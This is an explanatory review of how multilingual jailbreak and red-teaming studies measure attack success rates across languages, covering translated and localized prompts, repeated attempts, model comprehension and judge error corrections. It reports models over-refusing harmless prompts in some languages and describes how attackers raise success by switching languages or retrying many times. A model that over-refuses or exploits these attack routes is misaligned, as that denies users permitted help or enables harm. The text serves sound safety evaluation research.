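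The researchers suggest that models understand high-resource languages better and so follow unusual prompts in them better. This would explain why the logic jailbreak worked poorly in Telugu, where a model has to work out both the language and the formula. Some individual results fit this explanation less well. With the adversarial instructions, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 15% in English and 82% in Bengali, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 99% in English and 58% in Telugu. The unsafe rate also excludes responses that the judge labelled invalid, and weaker understanding could produce more of these in low-resource languages.

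Lemofouet and colleagues summarise this study as showing that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to both jailbreaks. That is accurate for the plain requests, but the results for the logic jailbreak suggest that low-resource languages are less vulnerable to it.

The open and closed models also differed on the plain requests. On HarmBench, GPT-4o's ASR was between 3% and 8% in every language. Claude Sonnet 4's was between 1.5% and 6%, and its ASR in English was among its highest. The Llama and Qwen models account for nearly all of the gap in the first row of the table. Llama 3.1 8B's ASR, for instance, was 6% in English and 50% in Telugu.

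### Five Indian languages

The gap can also vary among related languages. In *Lost in Translation? A Comparative Study on the Cross-Lingual Transfer of Composite Harms*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built CompositeHarm, a test made from 280 English prompts and their machine translations into five Indian languages, which bilingual students corrected. Half the prompts are deliberate attacks, and half describe harmful situations more directly. The researchers tested GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 32B, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting the first two.

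| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Results in Hindi were close to those in English, though the models refused slightly more often in Hindi. The large increases in attack success rate (ASR) were in Gujarati and Kannada, and they came mainly from Llama 3 8B. Its ASR was above 45% in both languages, which accounts for more than two thirds of each average. GPT-OSS rarely produced anything harmful in any language. ASR rose more steeply for the deliberate attacks than for the other prompts.

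Shukla and colleagues compare their results in Indian languages with a different study, in which models refused over 80% of requests in French, German and Spanish. They describe the Indian results as a complete collapse of safety partly because of this comparison, though they call it conceptual. The set-ups differ too much for the comparison to be evidence about language families. The other study used different models, and its English refusal rate was 82.7%, compared with 39.3% in CompositeHarm.

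Evasive or irrelevant answers, which are neither refusals nor harmful, made up an average of 56.0% of the English responses, the same share as in Gujarati. These averages don't support their claim that such answers are much more common in the Indian languages. The kind of response may still differ between languages. One model, asked in Kannada for help with a phishing email, replied with facts about the Kannada language.

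### Sixty languages and three kinds of prompt

The broadest test so far is MSafeTemp, a collection of prompts that *How I Aligned Your Model* introduced in October 2026. Its main evaluation starts from the same 200 HarmBench requests and covers 60 languages. The researchers tested eight open models with about 213,000 prompts each and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response. The judge was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, specialised for safety decisions.

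To build the prompts, a language model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks. For example, a request about a particular drug becomes a request about an "illicit substance". The model then translates this harmless template and fills the blanks in the target language. Each request has three templates per language (a main version and two paraphrases), and each template is filled in up to five ways. The prompts fall into three groups, called arms, depending on what goes into the blanks.

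- The translated arm has harmful words of the same general kind as the original.
- The localized arm has a harmful reference specific to the culture, such as a local extremist group, and the wording around it may change to fit.
- The benign arm has harmless words and measures over-refusal.

The table shows the HarmBench results. The first column covers the 200 original English requests. The second covers English prompts built from the templates, which makes it the better baseline for the translated prompts.

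| Model | Original English | English templates | Translated | Localized | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
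| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |

Olmo is the clearest example of a model that looks safe only in English. It refused or safely answered all 200 original English requests, but its attack success rate rose to 13.7% after translation. The rise wasn't limited to low-resource languages. The rate was 24.4% in Greek and 21.9% in Hungarian, compared with 7.8% in Amharic and 2.4% in French.

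Llama's ASR instead fell, from 13.0% to 5.3%. Part of this drop comes from the templates, since English prompts built the same way had an ASR of 8.0%. The 5.3% is an average, and results varied widely between languages. Llama's ASR was above 8.0% in 15 of the 59 other languages, and in Yoruba, Nepali, Japanese and Bengali it was above even the 13.0% for the original English requests. An English test would overstate the risk for Dutch speakers and understate it for Yoruba speakers.

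Qwen and GPT-OSS both had average attack success rates under 1% in every arm, so neither has a meaningful gap on this test, though GPT-OSS reached 3.1% in Zulu. GPT-OSS also refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.5% for Qwen. General caution therefore explains much of GPT-OSS's low attack success rate, and the use of a judge from its own model family may also have lowered it.

### Refusing more of everything

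The results on benign prompts help explain why Llama and Olmo differ. The next table compares the two models in seven languages, using the template version for English.

| Language | Llama: ASR | Llama: over-refusal | Olmo: ASR | Olmo: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| French | 1.4% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Japanese | 14.5% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
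| Greek | 10.2% | 2.9% | 24.4% | 1.3% |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 1.2% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% | 16.8% | 1.7% |

When either model has a low ASR in a language, it usually refuses more harmless prompts too. Llama almost never complied with harmful requests in Dutch, but it also refused more than a quarter of the harmless ones. In English it refused hardly any harmless prompts but complied with more harmful ones. Changing the language seems to affect how readily these models refuse anything that sounds dangerous at least as much as it affects their ability to tell harmful from harmless. On that reading, Llama's lower ASR in Dutch is better described as greater caution than as greater safety.

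The over-refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers asked safety experts to check the labels in 11 of the languages. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, often because they thought a softened or fictional prompt was still harmful. Each language had only one or two raters. Faulty labels would raise the rates for all models, so they can't explain why GPT-OSS refused nine times as many of the same prompts as Qwen.

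### What local references change

Researchers often criticise translated tests for missing harms specific to a culture. The localized arm was meant to measure how much they miss, and its average attack success rate (ASR) was lower for most models. Local references fitted only about 27% of the templates, so the localized arm covers a different mix of requests, and the lower ASR doesn't show that local references make prompts safer.

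A fairer comparison, across 12 languages, used pairs of requests that differed only in whether the reference was general or local. Apertus-8B had an attack success rate of 11.2% with general references and 13.1% with local ones, while Olmo's rates were 14.0% and 13.3%. Local references made little difference to how often requests succeeded, but they changed which ones did. Fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with either kind of reference succeeded with both. Of those that succeeded with only one kind, about 45% succeeded only with local references, and a test made by translation alone would have missed them.

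### Harder prompts and repeated attempts

A second part of MSafeTemp uses 500 requests from WildGuardMix, a collection made up almost entirely of jailbreak-style prompts, in 44 languages. The logic jailbreak tested by Atil and colleagues reversed the gap between English and other languages, but these prompts did not for most models, which suggests that jailbreaks don't generally reverse it. Against Olmo, Gemma and the two older Apertus models, translated prompts succeeded 1.7 to 3.3 times as often as English ones from the same templates. Llama was again weaker in English, where 11.9% of prompts succeeded, compared with 5.6% after translation. Gemma had been slightly safer in translation on HarmBench but was less safe here, so the direction of the gap can depend on the requests even for a single model.

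The tests also included localized HarmBench requests placed inside published jailbreaks. Qwen3.5-27B's attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 0.1%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose to 31.1% when they were placed inside the same jailbreaks. Apertus-70B's ASR was 30.9%, but this figure is less certain than the others because about 40% of the model's answers reached the 8,192-token limit.

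MSafeTemp also shows how much repeated attempts can raise a reported success rate, as combining languages did in 2023. Each HarmBench request has about 870 translated versions. Olmo's average ASR across these versions was 13.7%, but all 200 requests succeeded in at least one version. Qwen's average was 0.4%, but 42.5% of requests succeeded in at least one. The average estimates the success rate of a single attempt, while the higher figure describes an attacker who has hundreds of attempts and can recognise the one that worked. Both measures are legitimate, but they should not be compared with each other.

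### How far the gap depends on the model

Models are not consistently less safe outside English. Olmo and the older Apertus models have a real weakness in other languages, which appears on both sets of requests. Qwen3.5 has almost no gap, and Llama 3.3 is safer on average in other languages than in English. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since Apertus-70B has a larger gap than Apertus-8B. Two other judges, from a different model family, confirmed the direction of the main results on a sample of 5,000 responses.

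Safety training explains more of the gap between languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, researchers trained several smaller models further on MSafeTemp's WildGuardMix prompts. The average ASR on the multilingual HarmBench prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo-3-7B. It fell almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in the others. Llama's over-refusal barely changed, but Olmo's rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, and Llama's score on school mathematics problems dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%. The training prompts came from the same template method as the test prompts, which probably helped. Still, a gap that shrinks this much after one round of training isn't a fixed property of the languages. The experiment doesn't show whether heavy tokenization contributes to it.

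Old figures can be badly out of date. Yong and colleagues measured a 79% attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4 using AdvBench. When Atil and colleagues sent plain AdvBench requests to GPT-4o two years later, the ASR was 0.8% in Bengali and zero in Swahili and Telugu. The two studies used different languages and judges, but those differences alone can't easily explain such a large drop. ASR also fell sharply between versions of a small open model, the 8B Apertus. With version 1.5, its ASR on translated requests fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, while over-refusal rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. The new version's ASR was still 15.5% in Yoruba and 11.1% in Hausa.

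Two studies can also disagree about nearly the same model. On the same 200 HarmBench requests in English, Atil and colleagues measured an ASR of 13.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, and MSafeTemp measured 13.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. In the eight other languages that both studies tested, the average ASR was 20.9% in the first study and 7.2% in the second. Llama therefore looks less safe outside English in the first study and safer in the second. The newer version may have improved, but the studies also used different judges and translated the prompts differently, and the published rates don't show which of these differences matters most.

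## When attack success rates in two languages can be compared

The two conflicting results for Llama can both be correct for their own tests, because an attack success rate describes one set of prompts, one way of counting and one judge. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when a difference between two such rates supports a broader conclusion about safety.

An attack success rate (ASR) can be treated as an estimate of how likely requests of a given kind are to succeed. A tester might estimate this from the results of 200 prompts, just as researchers in a drug trial use the survival rate among their own patients to estimate the rate among all patients of that kind. The probability being estimated depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals an attacker might have, and what the attacker is allowed to do.

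Two attack success rates can be compared if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and each rate measures its own probability accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity. A trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would lack conceptual coherence, and adding more patients wouldn't fix that.

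Chouldechova and colleagues wrote mainly about comparing models and jailbreaks. Applied to one model in two languages, their conditions require that the requests ask for the same thing, that the model get the same number of chances to fail, and that a low attack success rate not result from the model misunderstanding the request. The judge also has to be equally accurate in both languages.

### Does the translation ask for the same thing?

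Translation can garble a harmful request or make it vaguer or harmless. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) checked samples of 500 prompts that a language model had translated from English and found errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. After a model assessed and revised the translations, taking the purpose of the test into account, the error rates were 12% and 3%.

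A translation error doesn't necessarily make a harmful request harmless. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) measured this by having a model label prompts as harmful or benign before and after translation. The model labelled 6.7% of the prompts it had found harmful in English as benign in translation. But it also disagreed with the known labels for 11.3% of the English prompts, so some of the 6.7% is probably due to its own inconsistency. A model asked about meaning instead judged that translation had softened only 0.3% of the safety and conversation prompts.

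Even a few softened prompts can distort a low ASR. Suppose a model has an ASR of 1% and translation makes 6.7% of the requests harmless, so the model answers them. The ASR rises to about 7.6% if the judge counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, but falls to about 0.9% if it counts only harmful answers.

One remedy is to check the translations, drop the doubtful ones and recalculate the results. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) did this for models that can retrieve web pages. In its strictest check, translation preserved the harmful intent of 93.6% to 100% of the requests, depending on the language. When only translations accepted by three different models were counted, harm still rose relative to English in the closed models and the larger open ones, and still fell in the smaller open ones. Poor translation therefore doesn't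 explain the direction of either change.

Translation quality also seems to explain little of the variation in results on Deng and colleagues' MultiJail prompts. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) estimated how much harder each prompt was for models to handle safely in a given language than expected from its difficulty in English and the language's general difficulty. Translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation in this extra difficulty. However, severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases, so checking translations is still worthwhile.

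The English originals can be faulty too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier jailbreak study had labeled harmful. They concluded that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might do so in seven, and would not in two. Translating such requests carries the fault into every language and can make a real gap look smaller. If 30% of a test's requests are harmless, and the model answers all of them and a judge counts each answer as a success, true ASRs of 5% and 20% on the remaining requests appear as 33.5% and 44%.

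### Translated, adapted and local prompts

An accurate translation may still describe a threat that makes little sense where the language is spoken. Testers can replace the foreign details with local ones, or write new prompts about local harms, but then the two tests differ in content as well as language.

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) varied the language of prompts separately from their setting. They took 670 prompts about national security and public safety that referred to American people, places or institutions, and wrote each one in English and in Korean, with American and with Korean references. For example, Groom Lake, a secret American test site, became the Anheung Test Site. Another 565 prompts had no local references and only needed translating. Native Korean speakers translated and adapted the prompts. Fourteen models answered the prompts, and a panel of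 three of those models scored all the responses for harm from 0 to 100.

Switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. A test that only translated the prompts would not have measured the effect of the setting.

The lower scores don't show that the models protect people better in Korean, because the prompts were jailbreaks that testers had refined by trying them on American models, and a trick that depends on wording or tone can stop working in translation. Lee and colleagues therefore reduced every prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences and measured how often the models complied. The average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points. The closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean. The five open general-purpose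 models complied 6.0 points more often in Korean, so they had looked safer in that language only because the jailbreaks worked better in English.

The closed models also refused harmless prompts more often in Korean (11.3%) than in English (7.0%). Refusals don't explain the whole difference in harm scores, because when models answered jailbreak prompts, the Korean responses were still significantly less harmful for 12 of the 14 models.

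*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) developed attacks separately for ten countries, each paired with one language, instead of translating finished attacks. Some harms are specific to a country, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, a large deposit that tenants pay in South Korea. Two native speakers per country selected the requests. An automated attacker then disguised each request in different ways until it had one successful attack against each of three models.

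The average attack success rate across ten leading models was 34.5% for the United States, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. These differences could come from the languages, the harms, or the strength of the attacks used for each country. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that with one language per country, they can't separate the effects of language and country.

Lee and colleagues also compared types of harm tested in every country with types specific to one country. The ASRs were almost the same, at 44.2% and 45.3%. This is weak evidence that local detail is unimportant, because the shared types also mentioned local banks, apps and laws. In MSafeTemp's matched pairs, local references mostly changed which requests succeeded, not how many. By contrast, Lee and colleagues cite CAGE, a benchmark on which prompts adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations.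 They point out that CAGE covers broader harms and uses prompts written by a model.

LinguaSafe combines translated, adapted and native material in 12 languages. This covers each language better than translation alone, but the native prompts have no matching versions in other languages, so part of the difference between two languages' scores may come from the prompts. On LinguaSafe's vulnerability score, where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.93 in Thai, 13.95 in English and 28.27 in Hungarian. Harder Hungarian prompts probably don't fully explain Claude's worse score in Hungarian, because Llama 3.1 8B scored better in Hungarian (34.28) than in Thai (38.68). English had the best score for only four of the nine models, although Ning and colleagues report that most models do significantly better in English than in other languages.

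### How many attempts count as one success

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. If each of k attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for trying several languages.

The table shows this effect for two languages, one in which every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt and one in which the chance is 3%.

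| Attempts per request | Language with 1% per attempt | Language with 3% per attempt | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.3% | 16.7 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 78.2% | 38.7 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.7 |

The model is the same in every row, but the gap between the languages grows from 2 percentage points to almost 39 and then nearly disappears. If the number of attempts also differs between the languages, the safer language can have the higher ASR. For example, one attempt in the weaker language gives an ASR of 3%, while 50 attempts in the safer one give 39.5%.

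Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which had reported ASRs of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher ASR had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the other had one. They also found that plain requests, with no jailbreak, reached an ASR of 83% on Llama 2 7B when each was attempted 50 times with highly random sampling. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

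For the same reason, an English ASR from a single attempt is not a fair baseline for Yong and colleagues' combined figure of 79%. A fairer baseline would give the attacker as many attempts in English as there are languages in the combined test.

Attack success rates (ASRs) can still be hard to compare when both languages use the same k, because requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose that in one language, 10% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, while in the other, every request has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt. With one attempt per request, the ASR is 10% in both languages. With 50 attempts per request, it is still 10% in the first language but about 99.5% in the second.

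Something similar may happen in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues gave models each prompt ten times and found that the same prompt more often drew a mix of safe and unsafe responses in low-resource languages. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments in English, making responses more random hardly changed the single-attempt ASR except at the most extreme settings, but it greatly raised the ASR over 49 attempts. Together, these findings suggest that repeated attempts would raise the ASR more in low-resource languages than in English. Testers who collect several responses per prompt should therefore report both the average success rate per attempt and the share of prompts with at least one success.

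### A model that doesn't understand the request

A model can get a low ASR because it doesn't understand the language, even when the requests and number of attempts are the same. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, tested for this in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They prepared 400 openly harmful prompts in English, 172 from existing test sets and 228 new ones about Nigerian harms. A Yoruba linguist corrected machine translations, and a native speaker translated the prompts into Pidgin from scratch.

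Six models answered each prompt once in each language. Two native speakers per language scored a 30% sample of the responses, 120 per model in each language, for harm and comprehension separately. The comprehension rate is the share of responses that showed the model had understood the prompt.

| Model | English: ASR | English: understood | Yoruba: ASR | Yoruba: understood | Pidgin: ASR | Pidgin: understood |
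|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 68% | 25% | 28% | 48% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 98% | 6% | 92% | 12% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 50% | 41% | 72% | 23% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 74% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 82% | 11% | 8% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 99% | 1% | 8% | 28% | 87% |

Averaged over the six models, the attack success rate (ASR) was 26% in English, 19% in Yoruba and 31% in Pidgin. The lower rate in Yoruba doesn't show that the models were safer in that language, since Aya and both Llama models didn't refuse a single Yoruba prompt in the sample. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the prompt, and Aya sometimes repeated a Yoruba greeting. Qwen's ASR of 1% similarly reflects that it understood only 8% of the prompts.

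Gemini's low ASR in Yoruba is different because the model understood 92% of the prompts and refused 55%. GPT-4o mini shows the clearest weakness in Yoruba, where its refusal rate fell to 1% from 47% in English and its ASR rose by 23 points, far more than chance would explain with 120 responses per language. Its 5-point ASR rise in Pidgin is too small to distinguish from chance.

The comprehension rates may also be unreliable. GPT-4o mini's rate was 72% in Yoruba and 50% in English, but it almost certainly doesn't understand Yoruba better than English. It also refused 47% of the English prompts, and its English refusal and comprehension rates add up to 97%, so the annotators may have scored many of its short refusals as showing no understanding. They can't have done so consistently, since Gemini refused 69% of the English prompts and still had a comprehension rate of 98%. A separate test with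 harmless questions would avoid this problem and show whether a model can read the language.

Correcting an ASR for comprehension requires counting the harmful responses among those that showed understanding, and that number can't be calculated from the two published rates. Dividing the ASR by the comprehension rate gives 88% for Aya in English and 89% in Yoruba, which would mean that the model was equally unsafe whenever it understood. But the same calculation gives an impossible 138% for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, so the annotators must have scored some responses as harmful even though they showed no understanding. This could happen when a model repeats an abusive prompt.

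Choi and colleagues separated refusals from irrelevant or incoherent answers, though they didn't score comprehension directly. The table shows four of the 27 models they tested that specialise in a local language.

| Model | Language | ASR | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | French | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Kumru-2B | Turkish | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
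| Param2-17B | Hindi | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | Hindi | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

Param2 has a lower ASR than Sarvam on the same Hindi prompts, but it recognised and refused only 3.1% of them, compared with Sarvam's 63.7%. Choi and colleagues call this pattern "comprehension-masked safety". Across the 27 local models, those with a lower ASR tended to give a higher share of irrelevant answers (correlation −0.81), partly because a response can't count as both a successful attack and an irrelevant answer.

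Poor understanding doesn't explain every low ASR outside English. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations (combinations of a model and its randomness settings), and 22 were least safe in English. Those 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, so they represent fewer than 22 models. The researchers checked whether Grok had misunderstood the prompts in other languages and found signs of this in only 2.2% of its responses. After they corrected for it, Grok's ASR was still 6 to 9 points higher in English than in the low-resource languages.

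### Three claims that need different comparisons

Researchers may use a higher attack success rate in Yoruba to argue that Yoruba speakers encounter more harm, that the model's safety training transfers poorly to Yoruba, or that attackers benefit from writing in Yoruba. Each claim is about a different probability, so each needs a different test.

| Claim | Requests | Attempts | Responses that show no understanding |
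|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the language encounter more harm | What people actually write in each language | As many as users normally make | Count as harmless |
| Safety training transfers poorly | The same requests, faithfully translated | Equal in both languages | Set aside, with their share reported |
| An attacker gains by switching language | The same goals, with the best available prompts in each language | The same total with and without the extra language | Count as failed attempts |

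Aya's ASR was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English. If people's requests resembled the test prompts, Yoruba speakers would receive fewer harmful answers, and an attacker with one attempt would be more likely to succeed in English. The lower ASR doesn't show that Aya's safety training works in Yoruba, because Aya refused none of the Yoruba prompts.

To compare how much harm speakers of two languages receive, each test set should represent the requests people make in that language, including how often they ask for something harmful. The prompts don't need to match across languages. A type of fraud that exists only in Korea, for example, belongs only in the Korean test. If the attack success rate is 10% in both languages but harmful requests are twice as common in one, its speakers receive twice as many harmful answers per request. XL-SafetyBench comes closest to this in content, but it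 can't measure how often people encounter harm because its prompts are attacks chosen for having worked.

**Transfer of safety training.** Here the prompts do need to match, and plain requests are better than jailbreaks developed in English. Zhang and colleagues try to separate the model's behaviour from the difficulty of the prompts with a method from educational testing, where pupils differ in ability and questions in difficulty. For model j, prompt i and language L, the probability of a safe response is

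$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much that safety changes in language L. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty that L adds for all models, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

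If translation garbles one prompt, most of the effect should go into τ, so the error distorts the estimate for the model less than it would a raw ASR. But if translation weakens every prompt in a language, the effect goes into γ, and we can't use the equation to distinguish it from a real property of the language. The method can help find faulty prompts, but it still needs good translations.

An attacker can gain from using a second language even when the average attack success rate (ASR) is the same in both. Suppose half of all harmful goals succeed on 10% of attempts in English and never in Swahili, while the other half succeed on 10% of attempts in Swahili and never in English. The average ASR per attempt is 5% in both languages. An attacker who makes 50 attempts per goal in English achieves about 50% of the goals, while one who splits those attempts evenly between the two languages achieves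 about 93%.

Testing this claim therefore requires results for each goal in both languages, not just an average for each language, and a baseline in which the attacker makes full use of English. In XL-SafetyBench, 99.3% of English attacks on Mistral Large 3 succeeded, so switching to another language could raise the success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points.

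## How judging errors that differ by language change the scores

A model can behave identically in two languages and still get different attack success rates (ASRs), because the judge may make more mistakes in one language than in the other.

A judge can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If a is the true share of harmful responses, then for a test with one response per request, as Chouldechova and colleagues show,

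$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR} \times a + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1 - a)$$

The first term counts the harmful responses that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

Here is an invented example. A model gives harmful responses to 10% of requests in both English and a second language. The judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.02 in English, but 0.70 and 0.15 in the second language. The expected ASRs are

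$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 11.3\%$$

$$0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.15 \times 0.90 = 20.5\%$$

The test shows a gap of about nine percentage points between the two languages, although their true rates are equal. The judge misses more harmful responses in the second language, which lowers the ASR, but it also flags more harmless ones, which raises it. The false alarms have the larger effect because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones nine to one. With a true rate of 80% in both languages, the same judge would give 76.4% in English and 59.0% in the second language. This judge would make a model look less safe in the second language than in English when the true rate is below about 34%, and safer when it is above that.

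A judge that is equally accurate in two languages can still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, each with a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. The expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second, so the judge undercounts successful attacks on the first model and overcounts them on the second. The same can happen with two languages.

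Judging errors can't shift an attack success rate by more than the share of responses the judge got wrong. If a judge gets 5% of English responses and 15% of Telugu responses wrong, its errors can change the gap between the two languages' rates by at most 20 percentage points.

### Recovering the true rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for a:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

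Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. In the invented example, it gives 0.093 / 0.93 = 10% in English and 0.055 / 0.55 = 10% in the second language.

The correction becomes unstable as the TPR approaches the FPR. If the two are equal, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero. When the two are close, small mistakes in estimating them can change the corrected rate substantially. With a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.20, a true rate of 10% gives an ASR of 21%. Estimating the FPR as 0.21 would then give a corrected rate of zero, while estimating it as 0.19 would give 18%.

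The judge's error rates have to be estimated from human-labelled responses, and the number of labels needed depends on how accurate the judge is. Suppose native speakers label 400 random responses in each language of the invented example, and about 40 in each set are harmful. The uncertainty in the TPR and FPR alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 12% around the corrected English rate, and 3% to 17% around the corrected rate for the other language, which needs the larger correction.

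English labels can't replace labels from the second language. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a tester can reuse one set of estimated error rates for several tested models only by assuming that the judge is equally reliable on all of them. Reusing English error rates for Telugu would similarly require assuming that the judge is equally reliable in both languages, which is what is in doubt.

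A very low ASR is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined model judges for customer transactions, concludes that without human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. The judge may have found no problems because there were none, or because it can't recognise them.

Some gaps between languages are too large for judging errors to explain easily. In MSafeTemp, the 60-language test from *How I Aligned Your Model*, Olmo's ASR was 0.2% in English and 24.4% in Greek. If Olmo's true rate in Greek were also 0.2%, the judge would have to flag about 24% of its harmless Greek responses. The same judge flagged only 0.4% of Qwen's responses to translated requests, averaged over all the languages. As long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, the ASR can't be lower than the FPR, so the judge rarely flagged Qwen's harmless responses. Olmo's harmless responses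 may be harder to judge than Qwen's, but an FPR of 24% seems unlikely. False positives could much more easily explain a gap of two or three points.

### How often judges disagree with native speakers

Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries ran a joint test in ten languages, partly to find out whether a model judge is reliable outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral Large and Gemma 2 responded to jailbreaks and to requests about crime, privacy and copyright. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and annotators fluent in each language then did the same.

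| Language | Responses on which judge and annotators disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

According to the annotators, the models' safety in every language was within about 10 to 15 points of that in English. The judge's disagreement rates in Japanese and Telugu were therefore as large as the differences the test was meant to measure.

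The judge did better in Swahili than in French or Japanese, so its performance doesn't match how much training text each language has. The requests weren't identical in every language, though. Cantonese had no jailbreak prompts, and these prompts caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages. Most languages also had few annotators, so one strict or lenient annotator could change a result.

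The judge and the annotator disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a named man's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the annotator thought the response enabled the test. Such errors lower the judge's TPR, so the model looks safer than it is.

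The institutes later tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much more disagreement between judges and annotators than in the chatbot test. Depending on the language, a large closed judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and a smaller open judge on 23% to 41%. The rates were generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but stricter in Mandarin. An ASR from these judges would therefore tend to be too low in most of the languages and too high in Mandarin, and applying the same correction to all languages would make the Mandarin result less accurate.

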